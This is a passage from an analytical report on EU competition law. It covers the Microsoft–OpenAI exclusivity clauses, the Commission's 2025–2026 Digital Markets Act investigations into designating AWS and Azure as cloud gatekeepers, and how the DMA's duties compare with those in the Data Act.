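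Article 102 would be harder to use. Azure was smaller than AWS in 2024, so the Commission would have had difficulty showing that Microsoft dominated cloud computing as a whole. It could have defined a narrower market, such as computing for training large models, or tried to show that OpenAI was dominant in AI models. Even then, proving dominance and exclusivity might not be enough. In its 2017 Intel judgment, the Court of Justice held that if the dominant company produces evidence that exclusivity cannot exclude competitors, the Commission must analyse whether it can.

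The best justification for exclusivity is probably the provider's investment. Microsoft agreed in 2019 to build new supercomputing technology with OpenAI, and a provider that builds for one customer takes a large risk if the customer can leave. But the lab could also cover that risk by promising to buy a minimum amount. OpenAI made such a promise in October 2025, when Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, so it is difficult to argue that exclusivity over computing was still indispensable by then. The promise is weaker evidence about 2019, when OpenAI had little revenue to back one.

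On the public facts, the restriction on sales through other clouds looks like the stronger basis for a case against Microsoft and OpenAI, because it helped Microsoft's cloud sales and OpenAI itself complained of limited reach. But AWS and Google Cloud could offer Anthropic's models, and Google had its own. The Commission would have had to show that these were not good enough substitutes, and the customer evidence needed to show that is not public.

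### What became of the inquiry

As of December 2026, two and a half years after Vestager's speech, the inquiry into the exclusivity clauses has led to no known formal proceedings, findings or closure. The Commission normally announces formal proceedings, but it can drop a preliminary inquiry without telling the public. It is therefore unclear whether the Commission found the clauses harmless, gave other cases priority or still has the file open.

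The law firm Hausfeld had thought the Commission's AI brief was likely to be a step forward, like its May 2024 brief on agreements between companies not to hire each other's staff. Two months after that earlier brief, the Commission opened its first investigation of such an agreement, against the food-delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo, as Hausfeld's *The EC’s Competition Policy Brief on competition in Generative AI* pointed out. Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025* called that case the most noteworthy development under Article 101 in 2025, a year of otherwise very slow enforcement. The Commission was more active against large technology companies over other conduct. In 2025 it fined Google €2.95 billion over online advertising technology and accepted Microsoft's commitments to unbundle Teams from Office, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *EC Publishes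 2025 Competition Policy Report*.

Meanwhile, Microsoft and OpenAI removed most of the terms the Commission had asked about. They loosened exclusivity over computing in January 2025 and ended exclusivity over sales in April 2026. No Commission order required either change, and OpenAI had commercial reasons to want both. It is not publicly known whether the inquiry also put pressure on Microsoft.

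The Commission could still impose fines over the old clauses, since it can generally do so for up to five years after an infringement ends. But it would have to spend years proving the effects of terms that no longer apply, and an order to stop using them would change nothing. A decision would mainly help other cloud providers and labs, which still have no ruling on how much exclusivity they can agree to. A case against the current contract would be weaker, because OpenAI is now free to buy from Microsoft's competitors and sell through them.

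## Designating cloud services under the Digital Markets Act

Designation under the DMA depends on a cloud service's size and its hold on customers. Both change more slowly than the terms of a partnership. In June 2026 the Commission took the preliminary view that it should designate Amazon and Microsoft as gatekeepers for AWS and Azure. It had not announced a final decision by 6 December.

### The two routes

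Under the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), a gatekeeper is a company that has a significant impact on the EU market and runs a "core platform service" that is an important gateway for businesses to reach end users. Its position must also be entrenched and durable, or likely to become so soon. The Act lists ten types of core platform service, including cloud computing, search engines and operating systems.

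The quicker route to designation relies on numbers. The Commission presumes that a company meets the requirements if it passes all of these thresholds:

- Company size: an EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year. The company must also offer the same service in at least three member states.
- Users: at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
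- Duration: those user numbers in each of the last three years.

A company that meets the Act's thresholds must notify the Commission, which then has 45 working days to designate it. The company can argue that its service is not an important gateway. Kirkwood (2025) reports in *Cloud Services Face Scrutiny Under the Digital Markets Act* that the social network X avoided designation on that ground.

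Amazon and Microsoft are easily large enough, so the obstacle is the number of users. The threshold of 45 million is about a tenth of the EU's population, which a social network could realistically reach. But the DMA's annex counts people as end users of a cloud provider only if they use its cloud services at least once in a month in return for some kind of payment. If a streaming company rents servers from AWS, its viewers pay the streaming company, so they probably do not count as AWS's end users. The streaming company counts as a single customer, however many servers it rents.

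The EU has a little over 30 million businesses, so a provider that counted each business once would miss the threshold even if it supplied all of them. Counting individual customers, or the employees of corporate customers, could bring the total up to the threshold. However, the largest providers sell mainly through contracts with whole companies, which makes individual users hard to count, according to a Bloomberg report that Kirkwood quotes.

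The annex also limits the definition of business users to those that supply their own cloud services from the provider's servers, such as a company selling online accounting software. A shop that only hosts its website there does not count.

If a service misses the thresholds, the Commission cannot presume that the company meets the general requirements and must show this through a market investigation. The DMA lets it consider the company's size, user numbers, advantages from data and scale, and ability to use its position in one market to gain power in another. It can also consider lock-in, meaning the costs and technical obstacles that keep customers with their current provider. The Commission does not have to rely on every factor.

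Pursuing services that miss the thresholds is unusual, as The Next Web's *Brussels moves to put AWS and Azure under its toughest tech rules* (2026) noted, but the Commission has designated such a service before. In April 2024 it designated Apple for iPadOS, the iPad's operating system, after a market investigation of nearly eight months. iPadOS had 11 times the required number of business users. Its number of end users was close to the threshold, and the Commission expected it to rise. The Commission has not published user numbers for AWS or Azure, so outsiders cannot tell whether they come as close. If designated, they would be the first cloud services on the gatekeeper list.

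### The investigations of AWS and Azure

The European Commission announced three investigations on 18 November 2025 (*Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*, 2025). Two concerned whether to designate AWS and Azure under the DMA. The third concerned whether the DMA's rules can deal effectively with unfair or anti-competitive practices in cloud computing. The Dutch competition authority, ACM, joined the Commission's team for all three.

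European leaders were meeting in Berlin that day to discuss digital sovereignty, or relying less on foreign technology companies. Recent cloud outages had also shown how many services depend on a few providers. Later that month, Google withdrew an antitrust complaint about Microsoft's cloud licensing terms because the Commission was going to examine the sector under the DMA.

The Commission announced its preliminary view on 25 June 2026. In the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), it gave grounds for each of the DMA's requirements:

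- Impact on the EU market: Amazon and Microsoft are already gatekeepers for other services. AWS and Azure have significant turnover and seem to have far outpaced their competitors in capacity and investment.
- Importance as a gateway: AWS and Azure are the largest and second-largest cloud services in the EU. Both have vast user bases, and high switching costs and a large ecosystem of connected products appear to discourage customers from leaving.
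- Lasting position: both have led the market for many years.

The Commission published no figures with these findings, but other evidence supports them. Kirkwood reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold more than 65% of the EU cloud market. Francesco Bonfiglio, a former chief executive of the European cloud association Gaia-X, says European providers' share fell from 26% to 10% between 2017 and 2020. In a separate inquiry that ended in July 2025, Britain's CMA found that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switched provider each year. That rate is consistent with lock-in, but some customers may have stayed because they were satisfied.

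The gateway requirement is the hardest to apply to cloud computing. An app developer needs Apple's App Store to reach most iPhone owners, but an online shop hosted on AWS could reach the same shoppers from another provider's servers, and the shoppers would probably not notice. The Commission therefore needs the evidence of lock-in to show that businesses cannot easily switch cloud providers. It can also argue that EU lawmakers evidently thought a cloud service could be a gateway, because they put cloud computing on the list of core platform services.

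In its June findings, the Commission also said that the two companies' AI tools and partnerships had become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement". AI is increasing demand for cloud services, and AWS and Azure appear to keep much of the new demand within their own ecosystems. A business that chooses a cloud for its AI models has good reason to keep its data and other software there too, because the models are more useful when they connect easily to both. The Commission can consider this effect without showing that Microsoft controls OpenAI or that their contract breaks antitrust law.

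This ground is probably stronger when the largest cloud providers are compared with small ones than when they are compared with each other. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models through its cloud two months before the findings. Customers can now get those models from AWS, so they have less reason to choose Azure. A European provider that cannot offer the leading models is still at a disadvantage. The Commission's announcement includes no survey or sales data, so it is unclear from it how often AI decides which provider a customer chooses.

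Amazon and Microsoft then had the right to examine the Commission's file and reply in writing. On 2 October, Bloomberg reported that the Commission had drafted a decision to designate both services and planned to adopt it in November, though the date could slip (Stan, 2026, *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*). The DMA asks the Commission to try to finish such an investigation within 12 months, in this case by 18 November, but the Commission can still designate the services after that date.

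The date slipped. On 6 December, *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026) cited a Reuters report in which two unnamed sources expected the designations, but the Commission had still not confirmed them.

### What a business on Azure would gain

Suppose a German company sells insurance software that it runs on Azure. It wants to add an AI model that Azure does not offer, and is considering moving to another cloud. Under the DMA, the company is a business user when it serves its customers from Azure, and an end user when it runs its own payroll there. Some of the DMA's duties protect only one of these two groups.

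| What the company wants | DMA rule | Effect if the Commission designates Azure |
|---|---|---|
| To use Azure without having to take other Microsoft products | Ban on requiring users to sign up for another core platform service (Article 5(8)) | Covers Windows and LinkedIn, but not Office |
| To let its customers log in through another company's service | Ban on requiring the gatekeeper's own identification service (Article 5(7)) | Applies |
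| To see other labs' models displayed as prominently as Microsoft's | Ban on favouring the gatekeeper's own products in rankings (Article 6(5)) | Does not apply, because the definition of "ranking" leaves out cloud services |
| To have Azure sell other labs' models on fair terms | Fair conditions of access for business users (Article 6(12)) | Does not apply; it covers only app stores, search engines and social networks |
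| To take its data elsewhere | Free and continuous access to data (Articles 6(9) and 6(10)) | Applies |
| To stop Microsoft from using its private data to compete with it | Ban on such use of business users' data (Article 6(2)) | Applies |
| To end its contract | Ban on disproportionate conditions for termination (Article 6(13)) | Applies, but the DMA does not define "disproportionate" |

A company that uses Azure can usually already connect to an outside AI model over the internet. A model sold on Azure is more convenient because it comes with ready-made connections to the company's data, and spending on it may count towards an amount the company has promised to spend on Azure. Article 6(6) would help if Microsoft tried to block the outside model, because it forbids a gatekeeper to restrict end users from switching between services they access through its platform. But it does not mention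 business users, and it does not require Microsoft to make an outside model as convenient as its own.

Article 6(7), on interoperability, might do more. One part covers only operating systems and virtual assistants, but another requires a gatekeeper to give business users, and companies whose services accompany a core platform service, free access to the hardware and software features that its own services use. An AI lab could argue that its model accompanies Azure and should connect to it just as well as Microsoft's models do. The Commission has not had to decide whether this argument is right, because it has never designated a gatekeeper for cloud computing.

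If the company left Azure altogether, the data rules would let it take its records without charge. Moving its software is often harder, because its engineers might have to rewrite the parts that depend on Azure's databases and security tools. Article 6(6) fits this situation poorly, because the company does not reach the new cloud through Azure. No other DMA duty clearly requires Microsoft to make its tools work on a competitor's servers.

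Foo reported in *EU targets Amazon, Microsoft cloud units for Big Tech “gatekeeper” rules* that designation would limit self-preferencing and require interoperability and data portability. Under the law's wording, cloud customers would clearly gain data portability. Their rights to interoperability would be less certain, and the main ban on self-preferencing would not apply to Azure.

### The third investigation

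Because of these gaps, the Commission is also investigating whether the DMA's obligations suit cloud computing. According to Kirkwood, the Commission is looking at obstacles to interoperability between clouds, limits on business users' access to data, tying and bundling of services, and unbalanced contract terms. It has 18 months, until 18 May 2027, to report.

The Commission could conclude that the existing duties are sufficient. It can specify how a gatekeeper must comply with Article 6, in proceedings that should take six months. For Azure, it could use them to decide which features Microsoft must open to other labs' models. But it cannot use these proceedings to apply a duty to a type of service that the DMA exempts from that duty.

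The DMA allows the Commission to extend an existing duty from one type of core platform service to another through a delegated act, a measure that updates the details of an EU law and takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The Commission could, for example, require fair conditions of access to cloud services as well as app stores. It could also extend a ban on tying core platform services together to the gatekeeper's other products, which might include Office. An entirely new duty would require Parliament and the member states to negotiate a change in the law.

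### Deadlines, fines and break-ups

If the Commission designated AWS and Azure in December 2026, the six-month compliance period would end in June 2027, weeks after the report on whether the duties are suitable is due. Any extension would probably take effect later.

The maximum fine rises from 10% to 20% of worldwide turnover if a gatekeeper commits the same or a similar infringement again for the same service within eight years. Both percentages apply to the whole company's turnover, so a fine over Azure could take into account Microsoft's revenue from Windows and Office.

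Article 18 of the DMA also allows structural remedies, such as ordering a company to sell part of its business. The Commission must first have issued at least three decisions within eight years finding that the gatekeeper broke the rules, though these can concern different core platform services. It must then carry out another market investigation and show that the gatekeeper has maintained, strengthened or extended its position. Any remedy must be proportionate and necessary.

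Under the same article, the Commission can temporarily ban a gatekeeper from making certain acquisitions. Like the duty to report acquisitions, the ban covers only concentrations, so it would not stop a partnership like Microsoft's with OpenAI.

### Objections from the companies and their critics

AWS argues that the EU already regulates cloud computing through the Data Act. A spokesperson told Reuters that adding "another heavy layer of overlapping regulation" would harm European competitiveness. The Data Act has applied since September 2025, and its switching rules cover cloud providers generally, not just gatekeepers.

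Under the Data Act, the insurance software company could leave Azure with no more than two months' notice, and Microsoft would normally have to complete the transfer within 30 days. From 12 January 2027, Microsoft could not charge for the switch, including for moving the data out. Providers of basic computing and storage must also take reasonable steps to help customers get comparable results on the new cloud. Providers of more complex services must offer open interfaces and let customers export their data in a common format.

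The Data Act's rules on switching providers are more specific than anything in the DMA, so AWS's argument has force on that point. According to Kirkwood, the Data Act has also led the large providers to reduce their switching fees. But providers can still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early, and the Act does not deal with bundling. ARTICLE 19, which had argued that Microsoft controlled OpenAI, complains that large cloud providers bundle cloud services with popular software at prices independent providers cannot match. The DMA's present ban on tying would not solve this problem either, because it covers neither Office nor discounts. ARTICLE 19 therefore wants the Commission to adapt the DMA's duties. Unless it does, designation will add less to the Data Act than supporters hope.

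Amazon also said that the Commission had disregarded the breadth of cloud services available in Europe, and that the new rules could deter investment and innovation. A wide choice helps businesses picking their first provider much more than those that have already built their software around one provider's tools, and the Commission is mainly concerned with the second group. Neither side has published evidence of how designation would affect investment. Virkkunen, the digital commissioner, cited record investment in cloud infrastructure as a sign of how important the sector had become, and argued that it needed fair and open markets.

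The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, has long wanted the Commission to designate the dominant cloud providers. Max von Thun, its Europe director, accused them of using unfair tactics to shut out competitors and lock in customers. Rebalance Now, a German group with similar aims, supported the investigations but also called for more cases under Article 102, because it considers the DMA too narrow. The table above supports that view, although cases under Article 102 would take longer.

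Christophe Carugati, a competition expert at the consultancy Digital Competition, objects that the DMA is turning from a remedy for specific competition problems into a political tool for supporting European industry. The Commission's announcements partly support him, since they mention Europe's "strategic autonomy" and "tech sovereignty" alongside fair competition. But sovereignty is not among the factors the DMA lists for designation. A decision that relied on it would be vulnerable in court, so the Commission will need to justify the designations by the companies' size, lock-in and lasting position.

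Microsoft mainly complained in June that the Commission had left out Google. A spokesperson said that "ignoring the growing power of Google Cloud and Gemini", Google's family of AI models, would tilt the market harmfully. If the Commission designated only AWS and Azure, Google could sell its own models through its own cloud without the duties that applied to its two larger competitors. That is a reason to investigate Google Cloud as well, but it does not show that Azure falls short of the legal test. The Commission could open an investigation of Google Cloud at any time, and the DMA requires it to check at least once a year whether other companies meet the requirements.
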